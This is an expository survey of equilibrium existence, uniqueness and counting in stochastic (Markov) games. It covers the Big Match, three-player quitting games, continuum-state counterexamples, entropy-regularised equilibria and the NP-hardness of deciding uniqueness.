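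This stopping probability is 1/11 at γ = 0.9 and 1/101 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by always guessing even. If player 1 stops with a fixed positive probability at each step, player 2 can always guess odd, so player 1 eventually stops on an odd guess and gets 0 forever. No stationary policy therefore guarantees player 1 more than 0 under long-run average reward.

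Keeping track of the round number doesn't help player 1 either. Suppose player 1 fixes a stopping probability for each round in advance. For any small ε, there is a round N such that the probability that player 1 stops after round N is below ε. If player 2 guesses odd through round N and even afterwards, player 1 averages at most ε.

No policy guarantees the full 1/2. Suppose one did and stopped with positive probability in round 1. Player 2 could guess odd in round 1 and flip coins afterwards, which would leave player 1 with less than 1/2. So the policy never stops in round 1. Round 1 has no effect on the long-run average, so the policy must still guarantee 1/2 from round 2 on, and the same argument rules out stopping in round 2 and in every later round. But a policy that never stops guarantees 0, so the Big Match has no exact Nash equilibrium under long-run average reward, in any class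 of policies.

Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can get as close to 1/2 as it likes by watching player 2's guesses. One way is to start a counter x at a whole number N, add 1 after each odd guess, subtract 1 after each even guess, and stop in each round with probability 1/(x+1)². Player 1 then becomes more likely to stop as even guesses pile up, which is when continuing gives low payoffs and stopping is likely to give a high one.

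To see what the rule guarantees, give counter value x the score f(x) = x/(2(x+1)), and let the score become 1 or 0 if player 1 stops on a win or a loss. Suppose x is at least 1. If player 2 guesses even, the expected next score is

1/(x+1)² + [1 − 1/(x+1)²] · (x−1)/(2x) = f(x).

If player 2 guesses odd, it is

[1 − 1/(x+1)²] · (x+1)/(2(x+2)) = f(x).

Player 2's guesses therefore can't push the expected score below its starting value f(N). If player 1 stops, the score equals player 1's average reward from then on. If player 1 never stops, the counter never reaches 0, because stopping is certain there. Odd guesses then never fall N behind even ones, so player 1 averages at least 1/2, which is more than any score f(x). Player 1's expected average reward is therefore at least N/(2(N+1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99.

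The counter leaves player 2 without a profitable deviation. It does not raise player 1's equilibrium payoff, because every policy earns player 1 an expected average of 1/2 against a player 2 who flips coins.

The counter needs more memory as the game goes on, about log T bits by round T. According to *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016), no finite automaton can replace the counter, but a rule that samples player 2's guesses needs, with high probability, only about log log T bits by round T. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman later proved that one bit is enough if player 1 also knows the round number and updates the bit at random.

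### From two players to many

In 1981 Mertens and Neyman proved that every finite two-player zero-sum Markov game has a value under long-run average reward. This value is the limit of the normalised discounted values as γ approaches 1. The policy they sketch in *Stochastic games have a value* (1982) works in blocks. In each block, the player follows the optimal stationary policy for some discount factor, and between blocks it updates a running score of its rewards against the value of the states it has reached. The next discount factor is closer to 1 when the score is high, but when rewards have lagged, the player becomes less patient, as in the Big Match.

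General-sum games have no single value, so theorists look for a uniform equilibrium payoff. This is a list of payoffs, one per player, such that for every ε > 0 a single policy profile is an ε-equilibrium in all sufficiently long finite-horizon games and gives each player a payoff within ε of the one listed. Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player game with finitely many states and actions has such a list. Stationary policies are enough in irreducible games, where the players' choices can never permanently cut them off from the recurring states.

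Adding a third player creates a new difficulty, as a 1997 game by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze shows. At each step, each of three players chooses to wait or quit. The game ends when anyone quits, and everyone gets 0 if nobody ever does.

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
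| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player would like the player before it in the cycle to quit. Suppose that in a stationary equilibrium player 1 never quits. Then player 2 gains nothing by waiting and quits, player 3 waits for player 2 to quit, and player 1 gets 0 when quitting would give it 1. So every player must quit with positive probability. No player quits with certainty, because if player 1 did, player 2 would never quit, which we have just ruled out. Each player must therefore be indifferent between quitting and waiting. Let b and c be the quitting probabilities of players 2 and 3. Player 1 gets 1 − c by quitting and c(3−2b)/(b+c−bc) by waiting. These are equal only when b = c(2+c)/(1+c²), which is larger than c, so player 2 must quit more often than player 3. By symmetry, player 3 must quit more often than player 1, and player 1 more often than player 2. This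 is impossible, so no stationary equilibrium exists.

The players can solve the problem by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first step, player 2 at the second, player 3 at the third, and the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs at the start are 1, 2 and 1 for players 1, 2 and 3. The player whose turn it is gets 1 whether it quits or waits, and nobody gains by quitting out of turn.

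Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. An absorbing game can leave only one of its states, as in the Big Match and the quitting game above. No general theorem covers four players, even in absorbing games, and no counterexample was known when Solan surveyed the question in *Uniform Equilibrium*. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) still calls the general case of three or more players open. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that such a payoff always exists if a mediator may send the players private signals during play.

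Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, prove that undiscounted equilibria exist in one class of games with any number of players. In these games, players receive 0 while the game is undecided, and every way of ending it gives every player a positive payoff. The joint actions that leave the game undecided must also meet a condition. Two of them are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and these links divide them into connected groups. No group may be "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of some set of actions for each player. Suppose two players can each press a button or not, and the game ends only if both press. The three joint actions that keep it going form an L in the two-by-two table of joint actions, so the group is not rectangular. Solan and Vieille show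 that a group is non-rectangular exactly when it has a joint exit like this one, where several players together can end the game but fewer of them cannot.

The proof builds an equilibrium from blocks of play, each with a fixed payoff that each player expects if the block ends with the game still undecided. If somebody would gain by ending the game alone, an ordinary one-shot equilibrium ends it with positive probability. If everyone expects more than they could get by ending it alone, the players use a joint exit, each choosing its part with small probability. The block is long enough for the others to check that each player chooses its part at the agreed frequency, and they punish a player who does not. Solan and Vieille then chain the blocks so that the payoffs expected at the end of one are nearly those at the start of the next, and the game almost surely ends.

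Quitting games fall outside this theorem, since a group with one joint action is always rectangular. In *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026) study the related class of stopping games, where the payoffs for stopping can change over time with random events that all players observe. They prove that approximate equilibria exist for any number of players if enough randomness always remains in future events, as in an endless series of coin flips. Players can then use the events as a shared signal of who should stop next. Three players don't need this randomness, because they can use a periodic scheme like the one above. For more than three players, the question is open without it, and quitting games have no outside events to supply it. In continuous time, some three-player stopping games are known to have no approximate equilibrium.

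*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of OpenAI's AI-generated results as of October 7, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for related games (mean-payoff, stochastic and parity). None of its titles concerns undiscounted equilibrium with three or more players.

### A continuum of states

Even with discounting, Fink's argument can fail when the states form a continuum, as when a state is a price or a stock of fish. The argument requires sequences of policies to have limits that preserve payoffs, and with a continuum they may not. Suppose that the states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and two players each earn 1 when their actions match. They divide the states into thin strips and both play left in one strip, right in the next, and so on. As the strips get thinner, each player's policy looks more and more like choosing left half the time in every state. Two players who independently did that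 would match only half the time, but these players earn 1 per step however thin the strips are.

Levy's *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (2013) gives a counterexample with finitely many players, two actions each, and deterministic transitions. The players take turns in a fixed order. The state records whose turn it is and an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs, and each move deletes the first sign.

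- If the first sign is plus, playing R ends the game and pays the mover 0.3. Playing L pays the mover nothing now, but 1 in present value if the next player plays L.
- If the first sign is minus, playing L ends the game and pays the mover 0.7. Playing R pays nothing now, but 1 in present value if the next player plays L.

A mover therefore wants to match the next player's action after a plus and do the opposite after a minus. Levy makes the rotation long enough that a mover's own next turn hardly matters.

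Suppose a stationary equilibrium exists. Each state has two predecessors, one that begins with a plus and one that begins with a minus. If the player in the state plays L with probability well above 0.3, the player in the plus predecessor plays L. If that probability is well below 0.7, the player in the minus predecessor plays L. At least one of these conditions always holds, so the player in at least one predecessor does not randomise. A player also has no reason to randomise if the next player doesn't. Let m be the share of states where the player randomises. These states lead only to states where the player also randomises. Each state reached this way has a randomising player in only one of its two predecessors, so the states reached have share 2m. Since they are all among the randomising states, 2m is at most m, and m must be 0.

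In almost every state the mover plays a definite action, and changing any single sign in the sequence switches it, so the mover plays L for exactly half of all sequences. But swapping two entries changes either no signs or two, so it doesn't change the action. By a theorem of Hewitt and Savage, a property of random sequences that is unchanged by every finite reshuffling has probability 0 or 1, not 1/2. The game therefore has no measurable equilibrium, meaning one for which averages over states are well defined. The argument still works with small errors, so the game has no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε either.

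This game has an equilibrium if players can remember the last move. The first player plays L, and each later player matches or reverses the previous action, depending on the sign the previous player saw. Every mover then gets the response it wanted.

Economists often assume that transitions are noisy, meaning that every transition distribution has a density with respect to one fixed distribution over states. Stationary ε-equilibria then exist for every ε > 0, but exact stationary equilibria may not. Levy's plan for a counterexample uses a one-shot game whose equilibria form a closed loop, plus two players who decide whether the game continues. The construction moves the other players around the loop so that each of these two gets a negative payoff now if they expect positive future payoffs, and a positive payoff now if they expect negative ones. Their expected payoffs must then be 0 everywhere,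 yet at least one of them gets a nonzero payoff at every step. Levy and McLennan published a corrected example in 2015, which also starts from a loop of equilibria.

Exact stationary equilibria do exist under stronger conditions. *Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3M Property and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria* (Fu and Page, 2022) reviews several. In Duggan's noisy games (2012), part of the state is noise that all players see and whose distribution depends only on the rest of the new state. He and Sun (2017) generalised this condition. Players can use the noise to choose between equilibria, much as they use public events in stopping games, and this provides the convexity that the fixed-point argument needs. Barelli and Duggan (2014) also proved existence for noisy transitions in general when players may remember the previous state and actions and condition on them as well.

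A more drastic remedy is to allow mixed strategies whose probabilities add up over finitely many separate events but not necessarily over infinitely many, as ordinary probabilities do. Every game with bounded payoffs then has a Nash equilibrium, whatever its players and actions. In the Big Match, player 1 could follow the counter rule with a starting value N drawn from a "distribution" that gives every finite set of numbers probability 0. N would exceed any given number with probability 1, so the rule would guarantee exactly 1/2. But no physical or computational procedure can draw such an N. The existence result does not contradict Levy's, because the players mix over whole plans for the game, which need not be stationary.

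### Players with a limited set of policies

Finite games with discounting can also lack an equilibrium if the players can't use every policy. For example, a neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, and the average of two of them may not be one it can represent. The set of available policies is then not convex, so Kakutani's theorem no longer applies.

Suppose a game alternates between states A and B whatever the players do. In each state they play matching pennies, which player 1 wins if the coins match. Play starts in A, and the discount factor γ is 3/4. Player 2 can use any stationary policy, but player 1's network has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and shows heads with probability θ in A and θ² in B.

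Against any fixed policy of player 2, player 1 can earn at least 0, because always showing heads (θ = 1) and always showing tails (θ = 0) earn opposite amounts. But for any fixed θ, player 2 can hold player 1 below 0. A fair coin requires θ = 1/2 in A and θ of about 0.707 in B, so player 1's coin is biased in at least one state, and player 2 can exploit it there. The game therefore has no equilibrium, since at an equilibrium player 1 would have to earn both at least 0 and less than 0.

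Approximate equilibria fail to exist as well. Player 1's safest choice is θ = 1/2, but with it player 1 shows heads in B only a quarter of the time. Player 2 then wins 1/2 per visit to B, for a total of (1/2)(3/4 + 27/64 + …) = 6/7. Exploitability, the sum of the two players' possible gains, is therefore at least 6/7 (about 0.86) at every profile.

Showing heads with probability 1/2 in both states would be an equilibrium policy for player 1. It is the average of the policies for θ = 0 and θ = 1, but no θ produces it. Player 1 could instead flip a coin before play to choose between θ = 0 and θ = 1. This restores an equilibrium if player 2 must commit to a stationary policy, but a player 2 with memory could exploit it, as in the previous section's repeated matching pennies.

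Restricting the allowed policies preserves existence if they still include an equilibrium of the unrestricted game, because the restriction only removes possible deviations. Many policy networks fall just short of this condition because they end in a softmax layer, which gives every action a positive probability. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player with such a network always gains by cooperating a little less often but can never reduce the probability of cooperating to zero. The game then has no exact stationary equilibrium, although it has an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε above 0.

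## When is there only one equilibrium, and how many can there be?

Shapley's contraction argument shows that a discounted two-player zero-sum Markov game has unique equilibrium values, though it may have more than one equilibrium policy for each player. Any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other. In general-sum games, different equilibria can give different values, and policies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together.

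### Zero-sum games: one value, sometimes many policies

Consider a game with one state in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column. Player 2 pays player 1 the amount shown.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 2 | 0 |

Player 2 always picks right, so player 1 gets 0 from every mixture of top and bottom. No mixture gives player 2 a reason to switch to left, so the game has infinitely many equilibria, all with value 0. If player 2 ever picks left by mistake, bottom earns player 1 more than top.

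In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, so are (x, y′) and (x′, y). Because y is player 2's best response to x, x guarantees player 1 at least the value against any policy of player 2. Because x′ is player 1's best response to y′, player 1 can get at most the value against y′. Playing x against y′ therefore gives the value from every state, and neither player can gain by changing policy. The same argument applies to (x′, y).

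A stationary policy is optimal from every state exactly when its action probabilities in each state are optimal in Shapley's matrix game for that state, computed with the true values. A player can therefore follow one optimal policy in some states and another in the rest, or average the two state by state, and still play optimally.

### General-sum games: equilibria multiply

Doraszelski and Escobar give an example in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games* (2010) in which two firms share a market that can support only one. At each step, each firm stays or exits for a scrap payment, and a firm left alone earns monopoly profits forever. Let the scrap payment be 1, the monopoly profit 1 per step, each firm's profit while both compete 0, and the discount factor γ = 3/4. If one firm exits and the other stays, the exiting firm gets 1 and the remaining firm gets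 3/4 × 4 = 3. Either firm can be the one that exits, which gives two equilibria. In a third, each firm exits with probability 1/9 at every step, and each gets 1.

The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose two players play the earlier matching game in each of S states, choosing left or right and each receiving 1 if they match, and their actions do not affect the next state. Future payoffs then add the same amount to every entry of a state's payoff matrix, so the players can use any of the matching game's three equilibria in each state, whatever they do in the others. The game therefore has 3 to the power S stationary equilibria, or 59,049 for ten states. If all ten states are equally likely at each step and γ = 3/4, each player's expected discounted payoff is 4 in the 1,024 equilibria without randomisation and 2 in the one that randomises in every state.

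History-dependent play adds infinitely many more equilibria. In the one-state matching game, the players can follow any infinite sequence of lefts and rights together, because neither gains by deviating alone. They can also randomise at some steps and match at the others. Randomising at step t lowers each player's total by γᵗ/2, and with γ = 3/4 the players can reach any total between 2 and 4 by choosing which steps to randomise. For general Markov games, Haller and Lagunoff (1999), in *Genericity and Markovian Behavior in Stochastic Games*, cite a "folk theorem" that Dutta proved in 1995. Under certain conditions, sufficiently patient players can come arbitrarily close, in equilibrium, to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than they can secure alone.

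The number of equilibria also depends on what the modeller includes in the state. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has one state and one stationary equilibrium, mutual defection. Doraszelski and Escobar add a state that stays "on" while both players cooperate and turns "off" for good after any defection. If the players are patient enough, this game has at least three stationary equilibria: constant defection, the grim trigger, and one in which both players sometimes cooperate while the state is on.

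### Almost all games have finitely many stationary equilibria

A game in which every reward is 0 has infinitely many equilibria, since every strategy profile is an equilibrium. Haller and Lagunoff proved that games with infinitely many stationary equilibria are rare. If we fix the players, states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factors, and draw the rewards at random from a distribution with a density, the number of stationary equilibria is finite with probability 1.

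Doraszelski and Escobar prove the same result by treating each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of continued play. In equilibrium, a player's probabilities in each state add up to 1, and every action the player uses has the same value. These conditions give as many equations as there are unknown probabilities. An equilibrium is regular if the matrix of the equations' derivatives is invertible. A regular equilibrium has no other equilibria close to it, by the implicit function theorem.

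The main step is to show that, for almost all reward lists, every equilibrium is regular. This was already known for one-shot games, but in a Markov game the payoffs of each state's one-shot game depend on the equilibrium itself. Doraszelski and Escobar show that once we fix the policies from the next step on, the map from rewards to these payoffs is linear and invertible, so we can vary the payoffs as freely as in a one-shot game by varying the rewards. The number of equilibria is then finite because the set of equilibria is closed and bounded. If there were infinitely many, some equilibrium would have others arbitrarily close to it, but regular equilibria are isolated.

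Regular equilibria also persist under small changes to the rewards, transition probabilities or discount factors. In the two-state game, raising player 1's reward for keeping from 1 to 1.1 moves player 2's probability of sending from 0.417 to 0.374 and leaves player 1's at 2/3. All 59,049 equilibria of the ten-state matching game are regular, so small changes do not reduce their number.

A result that holds for almost all games may still fail for every game in a family with special structure, because the family itself can have volume zero. Zero-sum games are one such family, since player 2's rewards must be exactly the negatives of player 1's, and games in which most rewards are exactly 0 are another. Haller and Lagunoff note that their theorem does not cover games in which two players revise their actions in alternate periods, and they needed a separate proof for these.

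### Why the number is usually odd

Herings and Peeters (2000), in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, prove that almost all games have a finite and odd number of stationary equilibria. They extend the tracing procedure of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which gradually turns an easy problem into the real game as a parameter t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0, each player responds to a fixed prior belief about the others, and the others' actual policies replace that prior as t increases.

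Suppose that in the one-state matching game each player's prior gives the other a 60% chance of choosing left. At t = 0 both choose left, and this remains a solution up to t = 1. Two more solutions appear at t = 1/6, one in which both players choose right and one in which each chooses left with probability 0.6 − 0.1/t. That probability rises from 0 at t = 1/6 to 1/2 at t = 1, so the two solutions meet at t = 1/6 and form a single curve with both ends at t = 1.

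For almost all games, the solutions form finitely many arcs and loops. One arc runs from the unique solution at t = 0 to an equilibrium at t = 1. Every other arc joins two equilibria at t = 1, so the total number of equilibria is odd.

Exact ties between payoffs can make the number of equilibria even. Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose left and 0 otherwise. The only equilibria are both choosing left and both choosing right. If the payoff for both choosing right is changed to a small positive number, the game has three equilibria, and if it is changed to a small negative number, the game has one.

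### What exhaustive counting found

By 2010, Besanko and colleagues and other economists had found several equilibria of a single model by following paths of solutions, but this method does not guarantee a complete list. In *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015) found every stationary equilibrium of a model in which two firms set prices and decide whether to buy the latest production technology, whose running cost falls over time. A firm's cost never rises, so the game never returns to an earlier stage. Their program solves the final state first and works backwards, trying every combination of equilibria along the way.

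In the basic model, each state has one, three or five equilibria, given what follows. When the firms invest simultaneously, the totals are:

| Cost levels | States | Stationary equilibria | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 127 | 0.008 seconds |
| 4 | 30 | 46,707 | 0.334 seconds |
| 5 | 55 | 192,736,405 | 45 minutes |

Most of these equilibria treat the two firms differently. The number of equilibria depends as much on the rules of the game as on its size. If the firms take turns investing and the technology improves at every step, the model with five cost levels has exactly one equilibrium. If the right to invest passes between them at random, a version with six levels has about three million equilibria.

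### Conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium

Deciding whether a given game has a single equilibrium is computationally hard, but some conditions guarantee it. One of them, strong monotonicity, limits how incentives change as the players change their behaviour. Let g(x) list, for every player and action, how fast the player's payoff rises with its own probability of that action under profile x. A one-shot game is strongly monotone if there is a number μ > 0 such that, for all profiles x and y,

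(g(x) − g(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −μ‖x − y‖².

The condition means that as the players move in any direction, their incentives to keep moving that way weaken. Suppose that x and y are both equilibria. No player gains by moving from either one towards the other, so g(x) · (y − x) ≤ 0 and g(y) · (x − y) ≤ 0. Adding these gives (g(x) − g(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0, which contradicts the condition unless x = y.

Ordinary finite games never meet this condition. A player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so if x and y differ only in one player's probabilities, the left-hand side is 0. We can add the missing curvature with an entropy bonus, which rewards players for randomising. The entropy of a choice with probabilities p is −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one action is certain and log k when k actions are equally likely. The bonus adds τ times this entropy to the player's reward at each step, for some weight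 τ > 0. An equilibrium of the game with the bonus is called a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995.

#### Zero-sum games: any positive weight

In a zero-sum game with one state, the two players' contributions to the left-hand side of the condition cancel and the bonus makes the total negative, so any positive weight on the bonus gives a unique solution. In that solution, each player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(the action's expected payoff / τ) (*Blind Inverse Game Theory*, 2025). The contributions also cancel in some games with many players, where each player plays a separate game against each neighbour in a network and all payoffs sum to zero. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) shows that such games can have several Nash equilibria but only one solution with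 the bonus.

With more than one state, a player's value is not concave in its own policy, so this argument does not apply to whole policies, but it still works one state at a time. If we include the bonus in each matrix game of Shapley's iteration, the update is still a contraction. It therefore has one fixed point, and each state's matrix game then has one solution. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove uniqueness for every τ > 0, assuming that play can start in any state. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, use the bonus to find approximate equilibria without assuming that the original game has only one equilibrium, an assumption made in some earlier convergence results.

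#### General-sum games: only a large weight

In the one-state matching game, let q be the probability that the other player chooses left. With the bonus, a player's best response is to choose left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(2q − 1)/τ)). At τ = 0.25, the game has three equilibria, in which both players choose left with probability 0.979, 0.5 or 0.021. The outer two merge into the middle one as τ rises to 1/2. For τ ≥ 1/2, only the 50–50 equilibrium remains, and in it the players earn half as much from matching as they would if they matched every time.

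A similar calculation covers any Markov game with n players and rewards between 0 and 1. If the bonus is defined to be 0 for uniform play and negative for any other choice, optimal values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). When each opponent's action probabilities in every state change by at most d in total, a player's action values change by at most (n−1)d/(2(1−γ)²), and its best-response probabilities change by at most that amount divided by τ. If τ is greater than (n−1)/(2(1−γ)²), the map from policies to best responses is therefore a contraction, and the equilibrium is unique. For two players, this threshold is 1/2 at γ = 0, which is exact for the matching game, but it rises to 5,000 at γ = 0.99, where a player's total discounted reward is at most 100.

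With plain entropy, even a huge weight τ may not guarantee a single equilibrium if the number of actions varies between states. Suppose that all rewards are 0, γ = 3/4, and two players each choose left or right. If their choices match, they move permanently to a state where each has two actions. Otherwise, they move permanently to a state where each has one. Only the state with two actions gives an entropy bonus, so the players want to match. Increasing τ strengthens this motive and the pull towards randomising in the same proportion, and the game has three equilibria for every τ > 0.

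### How far the bonus moves the solution

The solution with the bonus is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but it is close to one if τ is small. Suppose that a player in a zero-sum game deviates from it. The player cannot gain once we count the bonuses, so any gain in reward comes at most from changes in the two players' entropy. If the players have |A₁| and |A₂| actions, their entropies add up to at most log|A₁| + log|A₂| per step. The solution is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with

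ε = τ(log|A₁| + log|A₂|)/(1−γ).

*Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2023) gives a version that allows for error in solving the game with the bonus. If the bonus's weight τ is at most (1−γ)ε/(2(log|A₁| + log|A₂|)), then any ε/2-Nash equilibrium of that game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original. With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, τ can be at most 0.009 at γ = 3/4 and 0.00036 at γ = 0.99.

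In zero-sum games, a small weight therefore gives both uniqueness and accuracy. In general-sum games the two can conflict, because uniqueness may need a weight so large that the bound is too loose to be useful. In either kind of game, the bonus may not pick out the most useful solution. In the zero-sum game with top and bottom rows, player 1's policy approaches 50–50 as τ shrinks to 0, even though bottom never does worse than top and does better if player 2 makes a mistake.

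### Equilibria that do not fit together

Suppose two pairs of agents learn the one-state matching game separately. The first pair settles on left and the second on right. Within each pair, exploitability is 0 and each agent earns 4 when γ = 3/4. If an agent from the first pair plays with an agent from the second, they never match, so both earn 0, and either could gain 4 by switching. Testing each pair on its own would not reveal this mismatch.

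Suppose each pair in the ten-state version settles at random on one of the 1,024 deterministic equilibria. Two agents from different pairs then agree in every state with probability 1/1,024. On average they agree in half of the states and earn 2 instead of 4, no more than if they had chosen every action at random.

In the exit game, the players also disagree about which equilibrium is best. A firm that learned to stay against a rival that exits expects to earn 3. If two such firms meet, neither exits and both earn 0, less than the 1 that either could get by leaving.

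This kind of mismatch cannot occur between exact equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. In general-sum games, players need some way to settle on the same equilibrium. Herings and Peeters designed their tracing procedure partly for this purpose. For almost all games, it leads from a given prior to one particular equilibrium, but the players must start from the same prior. In the matching game, a prior that gives left a 60% chance leads to both players choosing left, and one that gives it a 40% chance leads to both choosing right. If one player uses the first prior and the other uses the second, one plays left and the other plays right.

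## Why is it hard to check uniqueness or count equilibria?

We can check whether a given profile is an equilibrium by solving one linear program per player. Showing that it is the only equilibrium requires ruling out every other profile. No known method does this quickly for all games, and one that did would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which researchers have sought fast algorithms for decades without success.

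### Satisfiability and certificates

The best-known problem in that family is satisfiability. A formula has variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses. A clause joins several literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula if every clause then has at least one true literal. For example, the two clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" are both satisfied when exactly one of x and y is true. We can try every assignment of a small formula, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰.

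A satisfying assignment is easy to check once someone supplies it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems with this property. Whenever the answer is yes, a short certificate exists that a computer can verify quickly, meaning in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-hard, so we can prove that another problem is NP-hard by translating formulas into instances of it.

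The class coNP contains the problems whose *no* answers have short certificates. One example is deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, since a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Deciding whether a game has only one equilibrium is similar, since a second equilibrium proves that it does not.

### From a formula to a game

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, translate a formula with n variables into a one-shot game for two players. The game is symmetric, so both players have the same actions and payoffs. A player can choose any literal, any variable, any clause, or a default action. The payoffs are:

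| Player's action | Other player chooses a literal | Other player chooses a variable or clause | Other player chooses the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1, or −2 if the two literals contradict each other | −2 | −2 |
| Variable | 2, or 2−n if the literal is of that variable | −2 | −2 |
| Clause | 2, or 2−n if the literal occurs in that clause | −2 | −2 |
| Default | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both players choosing the default is always an equilibrium, because any other action would earn −2 instead of 0.

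Each satisfying assignment gives another equilibrium, in which both players choose each of the n true literals with probability 1/n. Each player earns 1, since true literals never contradict each other. To see that neither can gain by switching, consider the alternatives:

- A false literal meets its opposite with probability 1/n, so it earns 1 − 3/n.
- A variable earns 2, minus n times the probability that the other player chooses one of its two literals. That probability is 1/n, so the variable earns 1.
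- A clause earns 2 minus the number of its literals that are true. Every clause has at least one true literal, so it earns at most 1.
- The default earns 1.

The game has no other equilibria. The default earns 1 against everything except itself, so players who do not choose it must average at least 1 each. When neither player chooses the default, their payoffs add up to at most 2, and to less than 2 if either chooses a variable or a clause. So neither player uses variables or clauses in equilibrium. Players also cannot mix the default with literals, because the default is strictly better than any literal if the other player ever chooses it.

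That leaves profiles in which both players choose only literals. If a player gave the two literals of some variable a total probability below 1/n, the other could earn more than 1 by choosing that variable. So each player must give each of the n variables a total probability of exactly 1/n. If one player sometimes chose x and the other sometimes chose "not x", both would average less than 1 and would prefer the default. So for each variable, both players always use the same literal, and these literals form an assignment. If the assignment left a clause unsatisfied, a player could earn 2 by choosing that clause, so the assignment must satisfy the formula.

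### A formula with two variables

Take the formula with the single clause "x or y". Since n = 2, the entry 2−n is 0. The eight actions have these payoffs against literals:

| Player's action | x | not x | y | not y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| not x | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| not y | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Variable x | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Variable y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
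| Clause "x or y" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Default | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The game has four equilibria:

1. Both players choose x and y with probability 1/2 each.
2. Both choose x and "not y" with probability 1/2 each.
3. Both choose "not x" and y with probability 1/2 each.
4. Both choose the default.

The remaining assignment makes x and y both false. If both players mixed "not x" and "not y", either could earn 2 by playing the clause instead, so this is not an equilibrium.

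Adding more clauses removes the other assignments one at a time:

| Clauses | Actions per player | Satisfying assignments | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| x or y | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| … and x or not y | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| … and not x or y | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| … and not x or not y | 11 | 0 | 1 |

The number of equilibria is always the number of satisfying assignments plus one. It can be even because these games contain exact ties.

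As the formula grows, the game stays small compared with the number of possible assignments. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives each player 701 actions, so the payoff table has about half a million entries. Whether this game has a second equilibrium depends on whether any of about 10³⁰ assignments satisfies the formula.

### Uniqueness, counting and quality

Deciding whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, and deciding whether it has exactly one is coNP-hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel first proved this in 1989. Conitzer and Sandholm's construction also proves several of Gilboa and Zemel's other results, some in a stronger form.

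Counting is hard for the same reason. #P is the class of problems that count certificates, such as the assignments that satisfy a formula, and a problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in #P. In these games, the number of satisfying assignments is the number of equilibria minus one, so counting equilibria is #P-hard. This is true even though Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Some games have infinitely many equilibria, and for these it makes more sense to count the separate connected pieces that the equilibria form. Conitzer and Sandholm show that this is also #P-hard.

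The construction also shows that it is hard to tell whether a game has a good equilibrium. Both players earn 1 in every equilibrium that comes from an assignment and 0 at the default. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives both players at least 1, which is the most they can both get at once. It is also NP-hard to decide whether player 1 uses a particular action in any equilibrium.

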